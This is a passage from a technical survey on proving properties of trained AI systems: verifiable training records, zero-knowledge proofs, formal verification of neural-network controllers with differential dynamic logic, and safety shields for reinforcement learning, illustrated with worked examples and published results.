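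A dishonest trainer could use the rounding records to choose among models. With 20 results near a boundary, the auditor would accept any of about a million combinations of rounding decisions. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives the trainer little room, since rounding changes the final model much less than reordering the data does. Their argument is reassuring but not a proof. The trainer can still select a model, as when choosing the best of 20 runs, but from a much larger number of very similar models.

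Donaghy and colleagues avoid rounding records by making every operation give the same result on every machine when training Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. The training software always adds numbers in the same order, rounds $a\times b+c$ twice (once after multiplying and once after adding), and calculates each random number directly from the seed and its position. Anyone can repeat a training step on a single ordinary computer, including one with an Apple or ARM processor, and compare the result with a published hash.

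This made training much slower. An optimised but unrepeatable version was about five times as fast on the same 48 GPUs, and hashing the weights at every step slowed Open-1B by another 22%. Partly because of this slowdown, Donaghy and colleagues trained the model on far less text than comparable models, and it performs worse. Repeatability within one company's own system seems to slow things down less. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports deterministic, batch-invariant kernels for training and inference of a frontier model, with minimal overhead.

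No single auditor can repeat all of Open-1B's training, so the plan is for many people to check different steps. Together they need to cover nearly all of the roughly 85,000 steps. If they checked a random 1%, they would miss a single dishonest step 99% of the time, and one such step could matter because a few training examples may be enough to plant a backdoor.

### Proof-of-learning and the attacks on it

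*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed a kind of evidence that requires less computation. The trainer saves the weights at intervals, along with a record of the data used. A verifier picks some intervals, repeats the training in each, and accepts if the results are close enough to the weights saved at the end of those intervals.

Exact equality is impossible when the verifier's hardware differs from the trainer's, so the verifier must allow for run-to-run variation, and forgers can exploit that allowance. The original argument was that forging a record for a stolen model would take as much computation as training the model. Within months, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) showed how to forge one with much less. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) found attacks that took less computation and worked under different verification settings. It also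 concluded that building a provably secure version requires a better understanding of how deep learning works. The bitwise methods are the better basis for a chain of proof because they need no allowance and so avoid this weakness.

### Proving training without revealing it

All these methods require the trainer to show an auditor the weights and data, but a zero-knowledge proof doesn't. It convinces a verifier that a computation on secret inputs gave a stated result, without revealing those inputs. The trainer first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights as a hash does but keeps them hidden. The trainer then expresses training as a long list of equations over whole numbers and proves that the committed values satisfy them. The verifier relies on cryptographic assumptions but doesn't have to repeat the training.

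Early systems handled little more than logistic regression. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) was among the first to aim at networks with millions of parameters. Kaizen (2024) proves steps of ordinary training for the image classifier VGG-11. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves steps of a kind of fine-tuning that takes less computation, because it leaves a language model's original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well the committed weights score on test data, not how they were trained.

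| System | Largest model | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | VGG-11, about 10 million parameters in a simplified version | One training step | About 15 minutes |
| Liao and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | One fine-tuning step on one example | Up to about 13 minutes |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | A score on chosen test data | 131 seconds for the main operations |

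At these speeds, proving 10,000 training steps of VGG-11 would take more than three months, and proving the fine-tuning of the largest model on 1,000 examples, one at a time, would take about nine days. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have proved the full training of a large language model in this way.

In Liang and colleagues' method, the trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test data, so the trainer can't adjust the model to suit the test or pick whichever of 20 runs scores best on it. But the proof covers a copy of the model with its weights rounded to integers, not a floating-point version that the company might deploy.

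People who use a model over the internet also can't see which file the server is running. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a committed model produced a given answer. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applied such a proof to the large language model DeepSeek-V3 but found it computationally intensive. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only some parts of the computation, chosen at random. In one test, proving the first and last of 47 parts and five of the 45 in between took 22% of the time needed to prove all 47. A dishonest change to just one of those 45 parts would go undetected eight times out of nine, so a user would need to check many answers to catch a server making such changes.

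### When the weights change

Changing even one weight gives a file a new hash, and the old proof no longer covers it. Sometimes a short calculation can extend the proof to the new file. Suppose each of the agent's estimates is a sum of weights times inputs, the weights lie between −1 and 1, and the inputs' absolute values total 10. Quantisation rounds the weights to fewer bits to save memory. With 8 bits, each weight moves by at most 0.004 and each estimate by at most 0.04, so an action estimated at 0.7 still ranks above one estimated at 0.3. With 4 bits, each weight can move by 0.067 and each estimate by 0.67, so the order might reverse. In deeper networks, these errors pass from layer to layer in the same way as the rounding errors in Murray's bounds.

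Fine-tuning has no such limit built in, so someone has to check the new network. Several methods reuse work from the earlier proof to make this faster:

- *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) saves effort with templates, sets of values partway through a network from which every path leads to an acceptable output. When the verifier finds that a new range of inputs lands inside a template, it can stop there. This was designed for many proofs about one network. Later work by Ugare, Singh and Misailovic carries templates over to approximate versions of the network, after rechecking them.
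- *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) addresses proofs that divide the inputs into many cases. The verifier starts from the division that worked for the old network, which often suits the new one too.
- *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (2023) concerns classifiers that add random noise to an input many times and take the most common answer. If the old network gave that answer with probability 0.9, and the new one disagrees with the old on at most 2% of noisy inputs, the new probability is at least 0.88.

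These methods still have to produce a new proof for the new file, and they help most when the two networks are similar. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that there might be little to reuse after a complete retraining, even with the same seed.

An agent that keeps learning changes its weights all the time, so a proof about one file expires at the first update. The developer can instead put the check inside the learning loop:

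$$w' := \mathrm{train}(w)\,;\quad \mathbf{if}\ \mathrm{check}(w')\ \mathbf{then}\ w := w'\ \mathbf{else}\ \mathbf{skip}$$

If the first weights pass and the check is sound, the agent only ever acts on weights with the desired property. The proof covers the procedure, and its invariant is that $w$ has passed the check. It allows training to return any weights, so it holds regardless of seeds, rounding and library versions. However, the agent must wait for each check. Murray's certifier, for example, would have to redo its one-off calculation, which can take minutes, after every update.

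The check also has to be a proof rather than a statistical test. If a test wrongly passes 1% of bad models, the chance that it lets at least one through over 100 independent updates can be up to 63%.

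## Can a controller with a neural network inside be proved safe?

If the network in that learning loop steers a car or an aircraft, the check has to rule out crashes. Refinement cannot produce a network that passes, because the weights come from training and their individual values cannot be traced to a specification. Someone therefore has to prove safety after training, from the finished weights.

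### Bounding a network's outputs

Most networks that verification tools handle consist of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative result with 0, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x)$. Suppose a car is at distance $p$ from a wall, and its controller sets its velocity with the one-neuron network $v=-\mathrm{ReLU}(p)$. The car then drives towards the wall at a speed equal to its distance. If the controller runs every $T=0.5$ seconds, the car will be at distance $p+Tv$ when the controller next runs. The task is to prove that $p+Tv>0$ for every $p$ between 1 and 2.

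Interval bound propagation pushes the whole range through the network, one operation at a time:

$$p\in[1,2]\;\Rightarrow\; v\in[-2,-1]\;\Rightarrow\; Tv\in[-1,-0.5]\;\Rightarrow\; p+Tv\in[0,\,1.5]$$

The lower bound is 0, which neither proves the property nor shows a collision. The true minimum is 0.5, because $p+Tv=0.5p$. The method missed it because it combined the smallest distance with the highest speed, although the car reaches that speed only at the largest distance. Splitting the range in two reduces the error. For $p$ between 1 and 1.5 the lower bound is $1-0.75=0.25$, and for $p$ between 1.5 and 2 it is $1.5-1=0.5$. Both are positive, which completes the proof.

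Splitting works less well close to the wall. On a range from $l$ to $u$, the lower bound is $l-u/2$, which is positive only if $u<2l$, so covering every distance down to 0 would take infinitely many pieces. Linear bound propagation avoids this by recording how each output depends on the input. When $p$ is positive, the neuron passes it on unchanged, so the tool derives $v=-p$ and $p+Tv=0.5p$, which is positive for every positive $p$. If the neuron's input can have either sign, the tool encloses the neuron's output between two straight lines. If those bounds are too loose, it treats the two signs as separate cases.

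A network with $n$ such neurons can have up to $2^n$ cases. Guy Katz and colleagues, who introduced the solver *Reluplex* (2017), proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete. Part of the reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 0 or 1, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_1-x_2)$ gives 1 exactly when the condition "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$" is false. A network can encode the whole puzzle with one neuron per condition and a few more to penalise inputs between 0 and 1, so a verifier that was fast on every network could quickly solve any such puzzle.

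Verifiers still do well on many practical problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The tool combines linear bounds with case splitting on a graphics processor. Vibecheck, which two researchers had Claude Code write over two months, came second with 3,108.

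The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters. The problems for that network concern changes to the pixels of one chosen image, whereas a safety proof for a controller has to cover every state the system might reach. The competition's problems on safety certificates for control systems are of this second kind, and they use networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

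### A car in differential dynamic logic

Proving that the car is safe half a second from now does not prove that it will never hit the wall. That takes a model of the car's motion and an argument that covers any number of steps. Differential dynamic logic provides both. Its programs, called hybrid programs, can contain differential equations as well as ordinary assignments, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X checks proofs about them. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, introduce the logic with a car like this one, but leave its velocity open:

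$$\begin{aligned}\textit{ctrl}&:\quad v:=*\,;\;\;?(p+Tv>0)\\ \textit{plant}&:\quad t:=0\,;\;\;\{p'=v,\;t'=1\;\&\;t\le T\}\end{aligned}$$

The controller picks any velocity, and the test after the question mark discards any that fail. The physical model, or plant, resets a clock and lets the position change at rate $v$ for at most $T$ seconds. The motion may stop early, so the controller may run more often than every $T$ seconds.

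The program *ctrl* is a control envelope, a nondeterministic description of all the control actions that have been proved safe in each state. At $p=1$ with $T=0.5$, it allows every velocity above −2. Its safety theorem is

$$T>0\wedge p>0\;\rightarrow\;[(\textit{ctrl}\,;\,\textit{plant})^*]\;p>0$$

The star means any number of rounds, and the square brackets mean that $p>0$ holds after every possible run.

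The proof uses the invariant $p>0$, together with $T>0$, and the only nontrivial step is showing that one round preserves the invariant. After $s$ seconds of motion the car is at $p+sv$, which lies between $p$ and $p+Tv$. Since $p$ is positive by the invariant and $p+Tv$ is positive by the controller's test, the car is still at a positive distance. The theorem therefore covers a trip of any length, but many tools that analyse a network together with its physical surroundings follow the system only for a fixed time, often a few seconds.

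Platzer says KeYmaera X's trusted core has fewer than 2,000 lines of code. The prover also relies on Mathematica or the solver Z3 for facts about real numbers.

### Turning the envelope into a test

The envelope can't run as it stands, because it doesn't say which velocity to choose. A method called ModelPlex converts it into a formula that any program can evaluate:

$$p^+=p\;\wedge\;p+Tv^+>0\;\wedge\;t^+=0$$

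Variables with a plus sign hold the values after the controller has run. The controller must leave the position unchanged, choose a safe velocity and reset the clock. ModelPlex also produces a proof that the envelope could have taken any step that satisfies this formula. Prebet and colleagues describe three uses for it.

The simplest approach is a run-time monitor. Suppose the car is at $p=1$ and the network outputs a velocity of −3. Then $p+Tv^+=-0.5$, so the monitor rejects that velocity and a fallback controller stops the car.

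The formula can also filter the network's choices. Suppose the network gives probability 0.6 to a velocity of −3, 0.3 to −1 and 0.1 to 1, and −3 fails the test. Justified Speculative Control, which Fulton and Platzer introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, picks −1, the most probable action that passes, whereas stopping the car would ignore all of the network's preferences. The method can also filter actions during training, so the agent doesn't have to crash to learn. The filter comes from a proof about continuous motion, unlike other filters, called shields, which come from MDPs or games. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) builds on this method and derives the set of possible actions from the form of the controller, for instance "brake" and "accelerate" for a simple train.

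Justified Speculative Control also checks the physical model by comparing the observed motion with the differential equations after each step. While they agree, the filter stays on, and Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent remains safe. When they disagree, the agent may take any action, because a proof about an inaccurate model doesn't guarantee that the actions it allows are safe. In preliminary experiments, rewarding the agent for returning to states that fit the model led it to enter fewer unsafe states. Lifting every restriction is debatable, though, because if a road is icier than the model assumes, the car should probably brake earlier than the filter requires, and it shouldn't be free to accelerate.

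The remaining use is to prove, before anyone deploys the network, that it always satisfies the formula. No monitor or fallback is then needed.

### The monitor in machine code

The monitor formula is about real numbers, and a robot runs machine code. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, built a pipeline that carries the safety proof from one to the other. Their example is a robot at distance $d$ from an obstacle, with a maximum speed $V$ and at most $\varepsilon$ seconds between decisions. It may drive at any speed up to $V$ if $d\ge\varepsilon V$, and it may always stop. The main part of its monitor is

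$$(d\ge\varepsilon V\wedge 0\le v^+\le V)\;\vee\;v^+=0$$

The robot needs 0.1 metres of free space to keep driving, because it moves at up to 0.2 metres per second and makes a decision every half second.

The pipeline has three stages:

1. KeYmaera X checks the safety proof for the envelope and the physical model.
2. ModelPlex generates a sandbox, a program that runs the untrusted controller, tests its decision and substitutes a fallback if the test fails. After the robot has moved, the sandbox also checks whether the sensor readings fit the physical model. KeYmaera X proves that the sandbox is safe.
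3. Verified translations replace real numbers with intervals of machine integers and produce a CakeML program, which CakeML's verified compiler turns into ARM or x64 machine code.

Intervals solve the rounding problem the same way the outward-rounding planner does. If the robot's distance could be anything from 0.099 to 0.101 metres, the program can't confirm that $d\ge0.1$, so it stops the robot. The proof still holds because stopping is always permitted.

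The stages use three provers. To connect them, Bohrer and colleagues used Isabelle to verify a checker for KeYmaera X's proofs, then translated the checker's definitions into HOL4, the prover used for CakeML. The trusted base includes the cores of Isabelle and HOL4, that translation, a parser, and the solvers for real arithmetic. It also includes the assumption that the untrusted controller can't overwrite the sandbox's memory, a kind of property that seL4's proofs address. According to the project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, later work used constructive hybrid games as a new foundation, which made execution more robust and supported more kinds of models.

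VeriPhy treats the controller as a black box, so the controller could contain a neural network of any size. This covers links 4 and 5 of the chain without any proof about the network itself. After an unexpected physical event, such as someone pushing the robot towards the wall, the sandbox can detect that the motion doesn't fit the model and raise an alarm, but it can't guarantee that the robot will stop in time.

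### Proving that a network stays inside the envelope

To do without the monitor, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, developed VerSAILLE. It reduces safety over unlimited time to a question about the network alone, namely whether the invariant implies the monitor formula for every input. For the car, the condition is

$$p>0\;\rightarrow\;p+Tv^+>0$$

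The network $v=-\mathrm{ReLU}(p)$ meets this condition with $T=0.5$, because $p+Tv^+=0.5p$, but fails it with $T=1$, because the car could reach the wall before the controller runs again.

The argument that this condition is enough has four steps.

1. Write a hybrid program that does exactly what the network does. Teuber and colleagues call it the network's nondeterministic mirror. For the car, it sets $v$ to $-p$ if $p\ge0$ and to 0 otherwise. The mirror brings the network into the logic, but nobody has to work through it by hand.
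2. Take any state in which the invariant holds. A network verifier has shown that the network's output there satisfies the monitor formula, so the envelope could have taken the same step.
3. The proof about the envelope shows that each of its steps, followed by the physical motion, preserves the invariant. It therefore still holds when the network next runs, and step 2 applies again.
4. By induction, every run of the system with the network is a run that the envelope allows. The network refines the envelope on all the states it can reach, and so inherits its safety theorem.

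A network that fails the condition may still be safe, because the envelope can be stricter than necessary. If the engineers assume $T=1$ but the controller runs every half second, the car can fail the check and still never hit the wall.

Standard network verifiers handle only linear conditions, but a car's braking distance depends on the square of its speed. Teuber and colleagues' algorithm, Mosaic, divides the inputs into regions and replaces each curved boundary with conservative straight-line approximations. It then passes the resulting linear problems to an existing verifier, nnenum. Because the lines are approximate, some of the counterexamples nnenum finds may be spurious. Around each one, however, a ReLU network is a linear function of its inputs, so an exact solver can check the original condition without dealing with every neuron.

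### Collision warnings for aircraft

Teuber and colleagues tested the method on networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The networks, each with six layers of 45 neurons, compress a large table of advice. The advice the pilot is already following determines which network is used. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues had already proved a control envelope for this task. The new proofs cover an intruder in level flight, 6 to 40 seconds before a near collision, but exclude cases in which the network reports no conflict.

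| Advice already in force | Result | Hours for the full analysis | Counterexample regions | Hours to the first one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | None | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | None | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 | 0.04 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 | 0.08 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 | 0.97 |
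| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 | 0.36 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 | 1.39 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 | 0.53 |

In one counterexample, the pilot is climbing on the system's advice when the network recommends a descent instead. An avoidable near collision follows six seconds later.

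The two positive results are proofs about trained networks, and each took about 20 minutes. The "do not climb" case also needed the exact solver, because the approximation alone gave false alarms. But both proofs assume that the intruder flies level. When Teuber and colleagues let it climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples for these two cases as well.

Good average performance can hide such failures. Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship in changing wind. The network did very well in tests, but the verifier showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space because it couldn't handle unlikely gusts.

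### A network on the highway

Prebet and colleagues applied all three uses of ModelPlex to a highway-driving controller. The organisers of the ABZ conference on formal methods had published a written specification as a challenge, along with a simulator called highway-env and some trained agents.

In the model, two cars of length $L$ share a lane, and the controlled car looks at the road at least every $T$ seconds. The other car may brake or accelerate as it likes, up to its physical limits. When the controlled car is behind, it can still avoid a crash as long as

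$$x_e+\frac{v_e^2}{2b_{\min}}+L\;<\;x_o+\frac{v_o^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

Here $x_e$ and $v_e$ are the controlled car's position and speed, and $x_o$ and $v_o$ are those of the car in front. In the worst case, the controlled car brakes at its weakest rate, $b_{\min}$, while the car in front brakes as hard as possible, at $b_{\max}$. Suppose both cars are 5 metres long and travel at 30 metres per second, with $b_{\min}=3$ and $b_{\max}=5$ metres per second squared. Their stopping distances are 150 and 90 metres, so their positions must differ by more than 65 metres. To hold its speed for one more second before braking, the controlled car needs another 30 metres.

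KeYmaera X proved that a car whose controller stays within these limits never collides with the other car, whether it drives behind or ahead. The proof leaves the speed limit, reaction time and braking power as symbols, so it holds for any values that meet the stated assumptions.

The network doesn't choose an acceleration directly. It gives scores $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ to braking, idling and accelerating, and the software around it takes the action with the highest score. This is the running example again, except that ties go to the slower action. Prebet and colleagues therefore wrote a second controller that picks an action by score and then applies the same safety check, and proved a refinement lemma:

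$$\textit{model}(\textit{ctrl}_{NN})\;\le\;\big(y_1:=*;\;y_2:=*;\;y_3:=*;\;\textit{model}(\textit{ctrl}_e)\big)$$

The original model, $\textit{model}(\textit{ctrl}_e)$, can reach every state that the more concrete program on the left can reach. The original has no scores, so the right-hand side lets them take any values. Using the lemma, KeYmaera X extended the safety theorem to the second controller in just over a second. All the proofs in the study took about three minutes in total.

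The lemma doesn't make a trained network safe, because a network on its own applies no safety check. The network must still meet VerSAILLE's condition: whenever the car can still avoid a crash by braking, the network must either brake or choose an action the car has enough room for. This condition involves squares of speeds, so Prebet and colleagues checked it with NCubeV, the tool that implements Mosaic.

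#### The supplied agents

Prebet and colleagues could not use the agents that came with the challenge. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car, but in the supplied configuration it only lowers a target speed by 5 metres per second. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15. A proof based on the specification would not have applied to these agents, so the team trained its own network with direct control of braking and acceleration.

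#### Results for two networks

NCubeV found this network unsafe and listed 14,917 regions of counterexamples. Prebet and colleagues ran the simulator from a sample point in each region. With the simulator's usual traffic, 538 runs ended in a crash, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. When the car in front made an emergency stop, the number of crashes rose to 3,593.

The network had little chance to learn about emergencies in the simulator. The simulated cars follow a model designed for studying traffic jams, and rarely brake hard. The simulator also always gave the controlled car full braking power, although the specification allows less.

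Prebet and colleagues then retrained with a smaller network of two layers of 16 neurons each. They started most episodes in states where a crash was still avoidable, and other cars had a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop in each control round. They also simplified the task by fixing the braking power at 5 metres per second squared.

| | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
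| Crashes in 1,000 test runs with emergency stops | 996 | 0 |
| Time for NCubeV to list all counterexamples | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes from those regions, usual traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes from those regions, emergency stops | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The retrained network had 1,000 clean test runs, but the verifier led to thousands of starting points from which it crashes. Clean test runs are therefore weak evidence of safety in rare situations. The crash counts are higher than the original network's, but they don't show that the retrained network is worse, because NCubeV checked the original with two cars on the road and the retrained network with up to five, and a region may be tiny or huge.

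The monitor and the filter worked much better. With either one around the original network, none of the 1,000 runs with emergency stops ended in a crash, and the average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5. The filter restricted the network slightly less, letting the car idle in 6.3% of steps, whereas the monitor never let it idle. These tests used a Python version of the monitor, without VeriPhy's guarantees about compiled code.

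#### Where the simulator and the model disagreed

The simulator also caused problems for the filter, because the simulated physics differed so much from the model that Justified Speculative Control would have switched itself off in most states. Prebet and colleagues had to weaken the check so that it tested only whether a crash was still avoidable. They also had to widen the permitted range of speeds, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside its own limits. This is a practical reason not to lift all restrictions whenever the model and the observations disagree.

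In 221 of the retrained network's crashes, the car would have crashed even if it had braked at once, which the safety theorem rules out. This happened because the simulator moves the cars in small time steps instead of continuously. With smaller steps, braking at once prevented these crashes, but the network still crashed in almost all of these cases.

Prebet and colleagues treated the written specification as correct and the simulator as wrong, which was reasonable here because the challenge came with a specification. They acknowledge that in other projects the model may be wrong instead. Either way, trying to prove the network safe exposed the mismatch between the two, which a good score in the simulator would have hidden.

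### Why only small networks and known physics

In the worst case, VerSAILLE's verification step takes twice as long with every added neuron. The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified have 270 neurons, and Prebet and colleagues cut theirs to 32 partly to keep the analysis manageable. Other methods that give guarantees over unlimited time had not handled more than about 30 neurons in similar settings. Tools that examine small changes to a single input can sometimes handle hundreds of thousands of neurons, but they cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs.

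The verifiers are also part of the trusted base. In the 2026 competition, nnenum gave 58 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues have a long-term goal to address this by requiring verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. Even a correct answer would apply only to the ideal network, so the deployed network would still need bounds on its rounding errors.

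Faster verifiers would not be enough, because the method also needs safe networks. Teuber and colleagues say that further case studies are held back mainly by a shortage of networks that are safe over unlimited time. The highway results support this, since even a network trained to handle emergencies had thousands of failures.

The method also needs equations for the surroundings and a proved envelope, which usually take expert knowledge of the system to produce. Its formulas describe quantities such as distance and speed, so the network must receive these as inputs or engineers must add a trustworthy way to measure them. Nobody can write a formula that covers, for example, all the camera images in which the car ahead is 40 metres away. Because many agents learn from camera images, *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the reliance on handcrafted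 states a major drawback of such methods.

Some of the competition's benchmarks get around this by replacing the camera with a second network that turns a distance and a few numbers describing the scene into an image. The verifier then analyses both networks together. The proof covers only images that the second network can produce, which may not include those a real camera takes in fog, through a dirty lens or of an unusual truck.

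## Can verified code around an unverified model carry the guarantee?

VeriPhy's sandbox and Justified Speculative Control put checks around an unverified controller when the system's motion follows known equations. The same approach works for finite models, models estimated from data, and agents that issue refunds or edit files, as long as someone can state how the agent's surroundings can behave.

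### A trusted fallback and a switch

In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, which lets engineers run an unproven controller on a real system. It has three parts: the untrusted controller, a simpler fallback controller that someone has verified, and a verified switch between them. Let $R$ be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe forever, and $\mathrm{Next}(s,a)$ the set of states that action $a$ could lead to from state $s$ before the next check. The switch obeys the untrusted controller only if

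$$\mathrm{Next}(s,a)\subseteq R$$

and otherwise hands over to the fallback. If the system starts in $R$, it never leaves, because the switch checks every untrusted action and the fallback stays in $R$ by definition. The proof doesn't mention how the untrusted controller works.

A weaker fallback makes $R$ smaller. A car whose fallback brakes gently has to keep further from the car in front than one whose fallback brakes hard, however well the untrusted controller drives.

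### Shield synthesis as a game

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, trace shields back to Simplex. A shield doesn't need a fallback designed in advance. An algorithm calculates the largest set of states from which any controller could stay safe, by treating the problem as a game. The agent picks an action, and the environment then picks any outcome that the model permits. The algorithm starts with all the states that are not themselves bad, and repeatedly removes those in which every action might lead outside the remaining set:

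$$W_0=\text{all safe states},\qquad W_{i+1}=\{s\in W_i:\ \mathrm{Next}(s,a)\subseteq W_i\ \text{for some action } a\}$$

This must stop because there are finitely many states, and the remaining set $W$ is the winning region. The shield allows action $a$ in state $s$ if $\mathrm{Next}(s,a)\subseteq W$.

Suppose a robot moves on this grid:

```
1 2 3
4 5 6
7 8 9
```

Cell 9 is a pit. Cells 3 and 6 are icy, and a robot on them slides down one cell whatever it does. Everywhere else it can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions. In the bottom row, though, wind may push a robot moving right one cell further. The first round removes cell 6, because the robot would slide from there into the pit. The second removes cell 3, because the robot would slide from there to cell 6. The third removes nothing, so the winning region is 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8.

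The shield therefore blocks moves to the right from cells 2, 5, 7 and 8. A rule that checked only whether the next move enters the pit would let the robot move from 2 to 3, and from there it could not avoid the pit.

If the agent's estimates in cell 2 are 0.7 for moving right and 0.3 for moving down, a pre-shield removes "right" before the agent chooses. A post-shield lets the agent choose "right" and then substitutes a safe action. With either shield, the combined system refines the shield's table of permitted actions, whatever the agent has learned. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) provides both in a Python library that works with standard training software, and describes writing the model of the environment as the main remaining obstacle.

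### When some risk is unavoidable

A classical shield blocks any action that might lead to disaster, however unlikely. On a real road this would rule out driving, so probabilistic shields allow some risk. Pranger and Könighofer define an action's risk as the probability of a bad outcome if the agent takes it and then behaves as safely as possible. Their shield allows an action if its risk is below a threshold that the user sets.

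A shield with a risk threshold limits the risk of each action but not of the whole run. Suppose a shortcut has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash and otherwise brings the robot back to a place where it could stay safe forever. A shield with a threshold of 0.1% would allow the shortcut every time, and after 1,000 uses the chance of a crash would be about 63%.

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) look for shields that limit the total risk. A classical shield is both safe and maximally permissive, meaning that it never interferes with an agent that is already safe. They prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, no risk-limiting shield can be both in some environments.

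In a version of their example, a coin toss sends a robot into a left or a right room, each with a safe exit and a fatal one, and the risk limit is 50%. A robot that would take the fatal exit in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but one that would take it in both is certain to be destroyed. The shield observes the robot in only one room, so it has no information about what the robot would have done in the other. Allowing both fatal exits would let the second robot break the limit, while blocking either would interfere with a robot that is within it.

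Heck and colleagues therefore aim for saturated shields, which stay within the limit and could not allow any further policy without breaking it. In the example, a saturated shield might allow the fatal exit in the left room only. To approach such a shield, their method starts by allowing only the safest actions and then goes through a log of the agent's past choices. It adds each choice if the most dangerous policy the enlarged shield would allow still stays within the limit.

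The method can also run while the agent is working, as long as it updates the shield only between episodes. Updating it mid-episode would allow the left fatal exit in episodes where the robot goes left and the right one in episodes where it goes right, so the shield would not stop a robot that takes both.

The table shows results for two simulated drone-delivery tasks with a risk limit of 20%. The agent was trained to ignore safety.

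| Shield | Crash risk, smaller task | Choices allowed | Crash risk, larger task | Choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | All | 91.2% | All |
| Classical | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Limit on each action's added risk | 24.0% | All | 13.9% | 91.5% |
| Built between episodes | 16.0% | 53.8% | 19.7% | 73.3% |
| Built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% | 20.0% | 74.3% |

The shields with a proven limit allowed two to five times as many choices as the classical shield. The limit on each action had no effect in the smaller task. In the larger task, it outperformed the proven shields on both measures, but nobody could have relied on that in advance. All these shields require the environment's exact probabilities.

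### When the probabilities are estimates

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each exact probability with a range estimated from samples. Suppose a move has never ended in the pit in 1,000 tries. A 95% interval of the type the paper uses still allows a probability of up to about 0.37% that it will. The shield has to be built for the worst values in all the ranges.

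Their shield keeps a risk budget $y$, which starts at the limit for the whole run. Before each step, the agent chooses an action $a$ and also assigns a budget $v(s')$ to every state $s'$ it might reach. The shield accepts the choice if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(a,v)}\Big[\max_{p}\ \textstyle\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')\Big]\le y$$

where $p$ ranges over the transition probabilities that the data allow for $a$. Each state's budget must cover at least the lowest risk achievable from there, and a bad state always costs 1. Since the average budget can't grow, the probability of reaching a bad state is at most the starting budget.

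Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every agent that follows this shield is safe and that, under some conditions, a safe agent loses almost no reward by following it. This is consistent with the theorem of Heck and colleagues because the agent now supplies information that the shields in that theorem lack. In the example with two rooms, the agent has to divide its budget before the coin lands, for instance by assigning 1 to the left room and 0 to the right.

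In tests on three types of simulated environment, the robust shields met their safety targets, while shields that treated the estimates as exact often missed theirs when data were scarce. With very few samples, the ranges were too wide to build any robust shield. Each safety rate was measured on only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the proof is much better evidence than the tests.

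The statistics also limit how a developer may use the data. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura et al., 2026) estimates safe regions in continuous spaces, with a confidence level that applies to a region chosen in advance. If a program searches for a region and tests it on the same data, or keeps updating the region as the agent learns, the guarantee needs a further argument. The same is true if a developer picks the best of 20 trained agents.

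### When the agent cannot see where it is

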